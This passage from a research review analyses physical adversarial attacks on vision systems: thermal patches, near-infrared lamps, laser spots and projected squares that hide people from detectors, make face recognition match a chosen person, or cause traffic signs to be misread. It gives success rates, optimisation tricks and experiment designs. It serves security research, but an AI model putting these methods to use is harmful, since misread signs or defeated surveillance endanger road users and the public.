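Zhou and colleagues used different lenses to change the size of their spots, and a wider lens made the spot larger but dimmer. If the same light covers a spot twice as wide, each point receives about a quarter as much. An attacker who wants a large, bright spot may therefore need more light than the lamp can produce.

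Adding lamps made the cap harder to adjust, and not every lamp was needed. Zhou and colleagues' optimiser designed five spots, but the wearer needed only three lamps in the physical tests because some of the calculated spots had drifted off the face or overlapped with others.

Kühr and colleagues' fan can draw a larger figure, but each lamp on it travels in a circle, so their prototype shows either a full disc or evenly spaced sectors. The sectors may appear at different angles in different frames, so the search tests several rotations at each position instead of choosing one.

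### Heat blurs the edges

Heat flows from warm places to cool ones, so a thermal pattern evens out, and its finest detail fades fastest. By the standard equation for heat conduction, alternating warm and cool stripes fade four times as fast when they are half as wide. An attacker can maintain the contrast by continuing to heat and cool the stripes, but this takes power.

Li and colleagues measured this trade-off by simulating their display of thermoelectric plates. They first ran the search without its penalties for heat flow and power use, then added each penalty in turn.

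| What the search considered | Attack success rate | Heat flow between plates (relative measure) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding only | 59.6% | 0.412 | 254 W |
| Hiding and heat flow | 56.7% | 0.187 | 268 W |
| Hiding, heat flow and power | 48.2% | 0.221 | 196 W |

Smoother patterns more than halved the heat flow between plates and made the attack only about three percentage points less effective, while saving power weakened it more. The simulated plates apparently had clean edges, though, so the test doesn't show how much blurring would weaken the real display. Li and colleagues also put insulation between the real plates because smoother patterns only partly reduced the heat flow.

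Near-infrared patterns don't have this problem, because a shadow or a printed mark doesn't spread across the surface. This is one reason Zimmer and colleagues could use so many small squares.

### Most thermal materials offer two levels

A sticker printed for an ordinary camera can use any of millions of colours at each point, whereas aerogel and pastes offer only two levels. Li and colleagues point out that pastes don't stay warm or cool for long, so the difference between the two levels can shrink.

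The limit of two levels comes from the materials and doesn't apply to infrared images in general. Cohen and Sharif's near-infrared camera recorded about 140 printed shades of grey, and Li and colleagues' plates can reach any temperature from 20 to 50°C.

### Small details need enough pixels

Thermal cameras often have far fewer pixels than ordinary ones. Suppose that a person 1.7 metres tall fills 100 pixels from head to foot. Each pixel then covers

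170 cm / 100 = 1.7 cm

At 1.7 cm per pixel, an aerogel square 6 cm wide spans about 3.5 pixels. Two or three pixels lie entirely on the square, while the pixels at its edges mix the dark square with the warmer cloth around it. At twice the distance, the person is only 50 pixels tall and the square spans about 1.8 pixels. At most one pixel across the square is then completely dark, and a pattern of small squares starts to merge into an even grey.

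Results from real cameras fit this calculation. Li and colleagues used a camera with a thermal resolution of 160 by 120 pixels to film a person holding their display. As the distance increased from 1 to 5 metres, the success rate fell by 54.5 percentage points to about 42%. They attribute the drop to the camera's resolution, which is plausible because the plates looked blurred in the more distant pictures, but they didn't repeat the test with a better camera. With a camera of the same resolution, the paste blocks lost much of their effect beyond 2 metres.

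Hu and colleagues argue that a thermal attacker should use large, smooth shapes because heat diffusion, low resolution, a single intensity channel and the available materials all make fine patterns hard to reproduce.

Camera resolution restricts the film too. Zimmer and colleagues grouped pixels into squares partly so that a camera could record the pattern. In the physical tests, 16 squares fit across the picture of the sign. The smallest sign in their simulation was 18 pixels wide, so each square spanned barely more than one pixel.

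### The object, concealment and handwork

A pattern must also stay on the object that carries it. After every step of the search, Wei and colleagues' program deletes any part of the patch that lies outside the person. Zhu and colleagues keep the centres of their patches inside set areas of the coat. Zimmer and colleagues' model crops some squares at the outline of the sign and removes others.

The need to hide the attack narrows the choice further. Paste and aerogel under a jacket can't cover the face or hands. A board of glowing bulbs offers more contrast, but Li and colleagues point out that people would notice it. Infrared light is easier to hide than visible light, but the attacker still needs a place for its source. Zimmer and colleagues put theirs at the side of the road, which they consider the only practical place.

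Many of the shapes in the table are simple because someone has to make the pattern. They include identical squares, blocks built from nine smaller squares, and patches without loose dots. Hu and colleagues let the edges of their cold patches curve but limit how far each edge may bend, which keeps the outlines continuous and easier to make.

Even a pattern designed for manufacture can lose much of its effect once it is made. The pattern from *Infrared Invisible Clothing* lowered the detector's average precision by 87.7% in simulation but by only 64.6% as a real shirt. For a random pattern, the reduction was 57.9% in simulation and 28.3% in the real test. Sewing probably explains only part of the difference, since the real tests also differed from the simulation in camera, people and background.

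### Counting the choices that remain

Each of the three lamps in Zhou and colleagues' cap has two position values, a size and a strength, for a total of 12 adjustable values. Their formula also has an overall strength, but this only multiplies the three lamps' strengths, so it adds no new patterns. A laser spot on a sign has four adjustable values.

Each square of the film is either shaded or open, so here we have to count arrangements. With 192 of the 256 squares shaded, 64 stay open, and the number of ways to choose them is

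256! / (64! · 192!) ≈ 2²⁰⁴

or about 2 × 10⁶¹. The sign's outline reduces this number. A round sign that just fills the picture covers about 201 of the 256 squares, which leaves roughly 2¹⁷⁸ different patterns on the sign itself.

For a rough comparison, suppose that each value of a lamp or laser has 100 settings that look different to the camera. The laser spot then has 100⁴ possible patterns, or about 2²⁷, and the three lamps have 100¹², or about 2⁸⁰. Even with 1,000 settings per value, the lamps would have only about 2¹²⁰ patterns.

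The film gives an attacker more arrangements to choose from, but these counts don't measure how strong an attack is. Many of the arrangements are nearly the same, because moving one open square out of 64 changes the picture very little. An attack needs at least one pattern that changes the network's answer and a search that can find it. The size and contrast of the altered area also matter.

Li and colleagues' simulations suggest that the number of adjustable values matters little when the area stays the same. Three of their designs form a board 12 cm wide if the plates lie edge to edge. Nine large plates hid people 35.1% of the time, 36 medium plates 21.9%, and 144 small plates 37.1%. The 144-plate design had 16 times as many temperatures as the nine-plate design, but its success rate was only two percentage points higher. With nine plates, widening each from 1 to 4 cm raised the success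 rate from 12.2% to 35.1% without adding any adjustable values.

Zimmer and colleagues' attack worked less well when smaller squares gave it more possible positions. Tiliwalidi and colleagues hid people from YOLOv3 using an ellipse with only four adjustable values.

### What restrictions do to the search

Having fewer values makes a search smaller but can also leave fewer patterns that work. The attacker may have to examine more candidates before finding one that works, or may never find one. Physical rules also mean that each candidate takes more computation to test, because the program has to simulate how the material, the body and the camera will change it.

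White-box attackers face a further problem with on-off patterns, which have no useful gradient. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, the makers of the 2022 aerogel clothing used a technique called Gumbel-softmax. It allows intermediate greys during the search and then pushes them towards black or white. With two levels, the value of a square is

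m = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + g) / T))

Here, a is the number that the optimiser adjusts, g is random noise, and T controls how sharply the square's value is pushed towards 0 or 1. If a + g is 0.5, the value is 0.62 at T = 1 and 0.99 at T = 0.1. The optimiser can therefore follow a gradient while T is large and get an almost black-and-white pattern once T is small.

Other rules, such as those for heat flow and scattered pixels, enter the search as penalties, and the attacker has to choose a weight for each. If the weight is too low, nobody can make the pattern, and if it is too high, the pattern may be easy to make but fail to fool the detector.

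Even a small set of choices can require many queries when the attack has to work under changing conditions. Kühr and colleagues test each placement with ten photographs of their display. If an attacker used an 11-by-11 grid and three shapes, there would be only 363 combinations of place and shape. Testing each combination in four rotations, with ten photographs per rotation, would require the classifier to process 14,520 pictures.

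The film removed the restriction on compact shapes. Any square may lie anywhere on the sign, and complicated arrangements are as easy to print as simple ones. Zimmer and colleagues say that this freedom let them use a plain random search, without rules about outlines. They also list a deployment time of about 50 seconds, compared with 5 minutes for the insulating patch and 30 minutes for the paste blocks. These times are a weak basis for comparison, because the 50 seconds can't include the search, which took about four minutes for each physical pattern, and the 5 minutes conflicts with Wei and colleagues' estimate of half an hour to make a patch.

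The film can still give each point only lamplight or shadow, with one fixed colour shift. The pattern also has to line up with the sign. Zimmer and colleagues' simulation allows for an error of 5 pixels in each direction, about a third of a square's width. They aligned the real projection by hand, using a live camera picture.

Bright light is the most serious remaining limit. In early tests with a weaker lamp, the attack worked only up to about 300 lux. A stronger lamp produced patterns that were clearly visible in the camera image up to about 1,100 lux, roughly a hundredth of what direct sunlight can reach.

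## Why most earlier attacks had no chosen target

Many earlier attackers didn't want a chosen target, so limits on a pattern's place and shape don't explain why their attacks lacked one. HOTCOLD Block and Wei and colleagues' insulating patch, for example, were meant only to hide people from a detector. Zimmer and colleagues include both among their examples when they contrast their focus on targeted attacks with earlier work, even though they distinguish hiding attacks from untargeted ones.

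### What the attackers were trying to do

| Outcome | Attacks |
|---|---|
| The goal was to hide a person or car, so no wrong class was needed | Niu and colleagues' tape; Zhu and colleagues' bulbs, clothing and car stickers; the paste blocks; the insulating patch; the curves, ellipses and grids; Li and colleagues' display |
| The researchers accepted any error | Sato and colleagues' laser spot; Kühr and colleagues' fan; the Maryland team's false objects |
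| The researchers tried for a chosen error and found it hard | Wang and colleagues' laser glasses |
| A chosen error worked | Zhou and colleagues' cap; Cohen and Sharif's glasses; ink on the skin (on edited pictures only); the Maryland team's false red light |

Most of the attackers wanted to hide something, which doesn't require a target class. The lack of one therefore doesn't show that their materials were too limited for a targeted attack.

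The laser spot is a less clear case. Zimmer and colleagues write that such attacks "can only reduce the model's confidence in correctly classifying input". This describes the search that Sato and colleagues ran, which minimised the score of the true class, but they chose that goal and a laser does not require it. They also used a round spot because it is the easiest shape for an unsophisticated attacker to make. They mention that specialised equipment could produce more elaborate shapes and several lasers could cover more of the sign. The attack therefore had few adjustable values partly because of the kind of attacker they chose to study.

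Only the laser glasses closely fit the claim that earlier attacks were mostly untargeted. Without guidance from a simulation, all the attackers could pass as someone in a large database, but rarely as the person they had chosen.

The false red light is a borderline success, because the attacker can't choose any other colour.

### Impersonation contradicts the broader claim

Some earlier infrared attacks could be targeted. The cap and the printed glasses both let attackers impersonate people chosen in advance.

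Later papers may have missed the cap's targeted results because they describe only part of the study. Sato and colleagues mention that the cap evades surveillance but not that its wearer impersonated four people. Zimmer and colleagues cite an infrared attack "for evading facial recognition", apparently the same one. Wang and colleagues mention the impersonations but call them untargeted. They also argued, a year before Zimmer and colleagues, that infrared light produces patterns too limited for targeted attacks.

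Zimmer and colleagues could reply that these successes depended on conditions their own attack avoids. The cap's wearer had to already resemble the victim, both face attacks needed access to the recognition model, and the glasses needed a laser. The team claims only to be the first to carry out *reliable* targeted attacks in the infrared without a laser.

The attack is limited by its dependence on the wearer's likeness to the victim, and the cap was less reliable than its four successes in four attempts suggest. The wearer's final distances to the four victims were 1.078, 1.127, 1.081 and 1.235, where anything below 1.242 counted as a match. The last distance was within the threshold by less than 0.01, so a slightly different pose might have undone the match. That victim should have been the easiest to match, because the starting distance was only 1.272 and the predicted final distance was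 0.947.

The point about model access is weaker. Access helps an attacker find a pattern that works, but it can't help if no pattern on an eyeglass frame or from three lamps could make a face match a chosen person. Zimmer and colleagues blame the limited range of possible patterns, but a white-box success is good evidence that the range was large enough in that case.

The printed glasses succeeded in about 78% of photos, even with a defended model included. In simulation, Zimmer and colleagues' attack got stop signs classified as a chosen speed limit up to 76% of the time with the German dataset and up to 98% with the American one. The tasks are very different, but these rates give no reason to call only one of the attacks reliable.

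If Zimmer and colleagues meant only attacks that add infrared light, the glasses don't count, and their claim to be first is defensible because the cap depended so heavily on likeness. But their statement about "all existing works" is still wrong, because the cap adds infrared light.

### One condition or all of them

A classifier divides all possible pictures into regions, one for each class. The attacker starts with a picture in the true class's region and can change it only in ways the pattern allows. An untargeted attack succeeds if any resulting picture falls outside that region, while a targeted attack needs one that falls in the chosen class's region.

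With f for the scores, s for the true class and t for the target, the conditions are:

- Untargeted: f_j(x′) > f_s(x′) for at least one class j other than s
- Targeted: f_t(x′) > f_j(x′) for every class j other than t

With 43 kinds of traffic sign, an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier picks any of the 42 wrong ones. A targeted attack needs a single pattern that meets 42 conditions, because the chosen sign must score higher than each of the others. The glasses had to match one person out of 361, so they had to meet 360 such conditions. The cap had to meet only one, because the software compared its wearer with a single victim. This may be one reason why so few adjustable values were enough for the cap.

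A simplified example shows how having few values can put a class out of reach. Suppose that an attacker shines a spot on a stop sign and can adjust only its brightness b, from 0 to 3. The classifier's raw scores, before it converts them to percentages, are:

- Stop: 3 − b
- Yield: 1 + b
- Speed limit 50: 1.5 + 0.2b

The speed limit score rises with the brightness b but is never the highest. Stop has the highest score until b reaches 1, where stop and yield tie at 2 and the speed limit scores 1.7. Above 1, yield has the highest score. An untargeted attacker can therefore succeed just by raising b above 1, but an attacker who wants the model to see a speed limit sign can't succeed at any brightness.

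Now suppose the attacker can also move the spot sideways by an amount h, from 0 to 1, which lowers the yield score by 1.5h. At b = 2 and h = 1, stop scores 1, yield 1.5 and the speed limit 1.9, so the targeted attack works. Moving the spot helped because it lowered the score of yield, which had outscored the speed limit. It would not have helped if it had lowered the speed limit score instead.

The laser glasses resemble the version with one value, because an attacker's embedding moves along a single path as the beam gets stronger. The attacker can pass only as people whose embeddings lie close enough to that path. Another attacker has a different path, so Wang and colleagues recommend recruiting more people.

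A targeted attacker also has to leave the object detectable, so light that helps someone hide can ruin an impersonation.

### Testing the explanation on faces

Cohen and Sharif's tests on edited photos check this argument fairly directly. They ran the same kind of attack on the same network but changed the number of people in the database, and so how many others the target had to outscore.

| People in the database | Dodging | Impersonation |
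|---|---|---|
| 361 | 100% | 91.01% |
| 100 | 100% | 94.95% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.78% |

With 10 people instead of 361, the failure rate for impersonation fell from about 9% to about 1%. This fits the argument well, because the frame and the number of adjustable values stayed the same. But impersonation still usually succeeded with 360 rivals, so having to meet many conditions doesn't make a targeted attack impossible when the attacker can adjust thousands of values.

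They also compared several goals for the search. When the search only raised the similarity to the target, impersonation succeeded 84.37% of the time. When it also lowered the similarity to the wearer's own photo, the success rate fell to 72.07%, even though the target's average lead over the wearer's true identity rose from 0.20 to 0.40. Other people must have scored higher than the target more often, so a pattern can get better at causing errors while getting worse at causing the chosen one. Penalising every close rival raised the success rate to 91.01%.

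Cohen and Sharif tried stickers instead of eyeglasses in edited photos, and impersonation succeeded only 58.43% of the time, compared with 91.01% for the glasses against the same network. This is some evidence for Zimmer and colleagues' view that a pattern's place and shape matter to a targeted attacker. But Cohen and Sharif don't report the stickers' size or their success rate for dodging, so the stickers may have done worse because they covered less of the face, and dodging may have become less successful too.

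### Some classes are closer than others

Besides restrictions on the pattern, the signs involved may also make a chosen error hard to cause. Zimmer and colleagues used the same projected squares for all their targeted attacks, but had far more trouble turning stop signs into speed limits than turning one speed limit into another. They suggest this is because stop signs and speed limit signs look so different.

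Their attack towards the highest speed limit succeeded more often than their untargeted attack, which they tested on many other kinds of sign. On American signs, all three targeted attacks succeeded more often than the untargeted one, which reached 97.95%. The starting sign can therefore affect the success rate more than whether the attack has to reach a chosen class.

Likeness to the human eye doesn't predict success very well, however. These are the rates for turning other speed limits into 20 km/h at 2,000 lux:

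| Original limit | 30 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99.30% | 91.33% | 81.33% | 99.33% | 92.00% | 88.67% | 95.33% |

The signs from 30 to 80 differ from the target only in their first digit, but their success rates vary by 18 percentage points. The 120 sign has an extra digit but was easier to alter than the signs for 50, 60 and 80. The attack could turn priority road signs, which are yellow and white diamonds, into signs as different as speed limits with an average of about 300 queries, while yield signs needed about 500. Zimmer and colleagues conclude that the choice of signs has only a minor effect, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation of the stop sign results.

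The ranking of targets also changed outdoors, where the patterns for the stop sign did better than those for either speed limit goal. This suggests that a ranking from simulated pictures may not hold on the road, though ten patterns and one pair of signs for each goal are too few to overturn the simulation results.

The distance a network puts between two classes is probably a better guide to whether an attack will work. Zhou and colleagues' computer study of faces supports this. All their searches had the same number of adjustable values, so the starting distance determined whether an attack usually worked or usually failed.

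### Losing the target on another model

When an attacker designs a pattern on one network and uses it against another, the chosen class is usually the first thing to go.

Two networks trained on similar pictures will usually agree on the right answer, and probably on many of the features that lead to it. A pattern that spoils those features can lower the true class's score in both. But the networks may disagree about which wrong class comes next. Suppose that a pattern on a stop sign produces these scores:

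| Network | Stop | Speed limit 50 | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to design the pattern | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| In the car | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Neither network recognises the stop sign, so the pattern has transferred as an untargeted attack. An attacker who wanted the sign classified as "speed limit 50" has failed, because the car's network ranks "yield" higher. A targeted attack has to meet all its conditions again on the car's network, whose decision boundaries the attacker doesn't know.

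Cohen and Sharif measured both kinds of transfer on edited photos. LightCNN-DVG is LightCNN with extra training on infrared faces, LightCNN-Rob is the defended version, and ResNeSt has a different design.

| Designed on | Tested on | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightCNN-DVG | LightCNN | 98.82% | 66.99% |
| LightCNN | LightCNN-DVG | 100% | 65.42% |
| LightCNN-DVG | LightCNN-Rob | 76.95% | 25.00% |
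| LightCNN | LightCNN-Rob | 68.93% | 37.10% |
| LightCNN-Rob | LightCNN-DVG | 96.24% | 41.30% |
| LightCNN-Rob | LightCNN | 89.52% | 26.48% |
| LightCNN-DVG | ResNeSt | 38.67% | 0% |
| LightCNN | ResNeSt | 41.28% | 0% |
| LightCNN-Rob | ResNeSt | 40.31% | 0.39% |

Impersonation success fell more than dodging success in every row. Between related networks, impersonation still worked in a quarter to two thirds of cases. On ResNeSt, the patterns still caused errors but hardly moved the faces towards the chosen person. Dodging succeeded about 40% of the time, compared with an error rate of roughly 9% on unaltered photos, but impersonation almost never worked. If a 40% error rate were spread evenly over 360 wrong people, the target would come up in about 0.1% of attempts.

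Transfer in the other direction was even worse. Patterns designed on ResNeSt let the wearer dodge the LightCNN networks in 1% to 20% of cases and impersonate the target in about 0.2%.

Cohen and Sharif didn't design their patterns to transfer, and they expect that existing techniques would raise these rates. One such technique, which Zhou and colleagues mention, is to design a pattern using several networks at once. Zhu and colleagues used it to make their insulating coat transfer better, but the coat only had to hide its wearer, so their result doesn't show how much the technique would help an attack that targets a chosen class.

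The wrong class can also change when the network stays the same but the scene differs from the simulation. Sato and colleagues designed a laser spot for a speed limit sign with the laser directly in front. When they moved the laser 20 degrees to the right, the classifier still misread the sign every time, but never as the class predicted in simulation. At 20 degrees to the left, it gave that class every time. In night-time drives at three speeds, the same classifier misread at least 99% of frames at each speed, but gave the predicted class in only 31%, 0% and 16% of frames.

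These results don't fully test a targeted attack. Sato and colleagues' search ignored which wrong class the model predicted, so that class may have scored only slightly higher than the others. A targeted search for a spot that gave one class a larger lead over a range of angles would probably have made the error more stable.

Neither Zimmer and colleagues nor Kühr and colleagues, who developed the newest near-infrared attacks, tested how well a chosen class transfers between networks. An error that several networks make for the same visual reason might transfer quite well. The "no vehicles" prediction that Kühr and colleagues' fan often produced could be an example, but the attacker would have to accept whichever error the networks shared.

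Zimmer and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, that an attacker could use their own car and read the recognised sign from its dashboard. If the victim's car used the same software, the pattern wouldn't need to transfer to another network. But a dashboard shows only the final class, and their search needs the scores of all classes to tell whether a failed pattern is getting closer to working.

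### A chosen class in a thermal image

The thermal attacks by Zhu, Wei, Hu, Tiliwalidi, Li and their colleagues all aimed to hide something, so they do not show whether heat or insulation could make a detector report a particular wrong class, such as a car instead of a person or a van instead of a lorry. A detector trained on street scenes with several kinds of object could make such an error, but one trained to find only people could not, because it has no other class to report.

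An attacker would need to change more than the target label in the existing searches. Most of them lower the objectness score, and if it falls too far, the detector reports nothing. A targeted attack would have to meet two conditions for the same box:

- The detector's confidence in the box stays above its threshold
- The chosen class scores higher than every other class

The patterns that hide people best may therefore be a poor starting point for targeted attacks. Disguising one kind of vehicle as another would probably be easier than disguising a person as a car, since vehicles have more similar outlines and hot areas. Li and colleagues' display seems the most promising existing device for testing this, because it isn't limited to two brightness levels. But heat flow and low camera resolution would still blur the details that distinguish classes.

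The near-infrared evidence also leaves out targeted attacks on detectors. Zimmer and colleagues ran their targeted attacks only on classifiers that received a cropped picture of the sign. Against detectors, they only tried to hide signs. They therefore didn't test whether projected squares can make a detector find a sign but assign it a chosen wrong class.

### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet compared the earlier pattern shapes with the projected squares on the same targeted task. Zimmer and colleagues adapted the paste blocks and the insulating patch to traffic signs, but compared them with the squares only in untargeted attacks. Testing their explanation would require giving each kind of pattern the same targets and the same chance to reach them.

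Much of a comparison between the patterns would be straightforward to set up, because the code and a set of infrared sign photographs have been published. A fair comparison would use the same stop signs and speed limit signs, light level and query limit for every pattern. It would run an untargeted search for each pattern, then a targeted search for each chosen class. The area in shadow or under the lamp would also have to be equal, since a large pattern may succeed simply because it changes more of the picture.

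If compact patches caused errors almost as often as scattered squares but rarely made the model output the chosen class, that would strongly support the view that restrictions on shape prevented targeted attacks. If the patches produced the chosen class nearly as often as the squares did, a better explanation would be that earlier researchers had chosen a different goal.

The experiment could also test place and shape separately. One version would keep the squares within one part of the sign but allow any arrangement there, and another would let them lie anywhere as long as they formed a single patch. Zimmer and colleagues' test with only 16 squares comes closest to this, but it also changed the shaded area and still let the squares lie anywhere on the sign.

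For the laser spot, a researcher could map the results instead of running a targeted search. Ten settings for each of the four adjustable values give 10,000 simulated pictures per sign. Running them all through the classifier would show which wrong classes appear and how large a range of settings produces each one. A class that appeared in only a few isolated pictures would be a poor target, because a small error in aim or brightness would make the classifier output a different class.

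The same kind of count for random squares would show whether Zimmer and colleagues' classifier tends to read a covered speed limit sign as the highest limit. Comparing all possible targets would avoid this problem, because the result would not depend on a single class that the classifier easily picks by mistake.

Simulation alone wouldn't be enough, because Sato and colleagues' real spots often produced a different class from the simulated ones. As a final test, researchers would have to project the best pattern of each kind onto real signs and record which class the software reports as the camera approaches.
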